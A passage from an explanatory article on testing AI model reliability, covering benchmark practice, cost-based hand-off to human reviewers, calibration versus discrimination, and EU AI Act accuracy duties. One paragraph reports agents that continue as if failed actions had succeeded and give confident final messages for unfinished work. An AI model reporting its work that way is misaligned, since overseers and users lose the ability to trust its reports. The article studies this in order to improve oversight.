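3. **Match the workload.** Compare variations that have similar numbers, similar length and the same number of steps. Report harder calculations separately, because users may need those too.
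4. **Keep random and searched samples apart.** Use the search to find weaknesses and the random sample to estimate failure rates, and report the two separately.
5. **Repeat the runs.** Use the same reasoning effort, tools and sampling settings as in deployment. Estimating pass^k with the standard formula takes at least k attempts per variation.
6. **Cluster the intervals by template.** Resample whole templates, as in the re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic.
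7. **Test again after every change.** While Kelly and colleagues were working on their benchmark, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that relied on the old model's results would have been using a model it had never tested.

A small team may not have the resources to do all of this. Verified variations and a random sample from real use matter most, because without them the other steps precisely measure something other than the model's reliability in real use.

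### When to hand a case to a person

A model that isn't reliable enough to handle every case alone may still be able to handle most of them. Let p be the chance that the model is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody notices, and R the cost of a review. If the reviewer would catch the error, handing over the case makes sense when

p × L > R.

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $200, the system should send for review every case with more than a 2.5% chance of failure.

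Estimating p for a single case is difficult. *Calibration* means that a model's reported confidence matches its success rate, so that, for example, it succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* means that it reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that succeeds on 93% of tasks and always reports 93% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help reviewers choose which cases to check.

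Discrimination is still unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where it was worse for some of the newest models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published scientific results. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and no agent's confidence separated correct from incorrect results better than guessing.

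Agents also often fail to recognize that they should stop or do something else. On the data-analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) where the right decision is to change course, 11 of the 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, agents sometimes continued as if a failed action had succeeded, so a confident final message is poor evidence that the work is done.

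Developers can look for other warning signs, such as an input outside the range they tested or two runs that disagree. Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake. A second run is also safe only if the first hasn't already sent a payment or changed a record. The label-free probe of Ishraq and colleagues requires the model to process the question only once, but its relationship to robustness reversed on a second set of problems, so it isn't ready for this use.

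An imperfect signal can still help. In the earlier example with 20% hard inputs, suppose a filter catches 70% of the hard inputs and also flags 10% of the ordinary ones. People then review 22% of cases. If they correct every error they see, the overall error rate falls from 16% to 7.2%. But the model still gets about 9% of the unreviewed cases wrong, which may be far too many.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so handing over a case helps most where people are better than the model. In Humanity's First Exam, people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics, logic and language, while models did best on mathematics and worst on images. Sending difficult calculations to a person may therefore help less than sending unclear photographs.

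### What EU law will require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy levels, and how they measured them, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, which may involve backup plans or other fail-safes. The article sets no minimum score and doesn't require pass^k or any other specific measure, so a provider could formally comply by reporting an average that obscures unreliable cases. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical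 devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).
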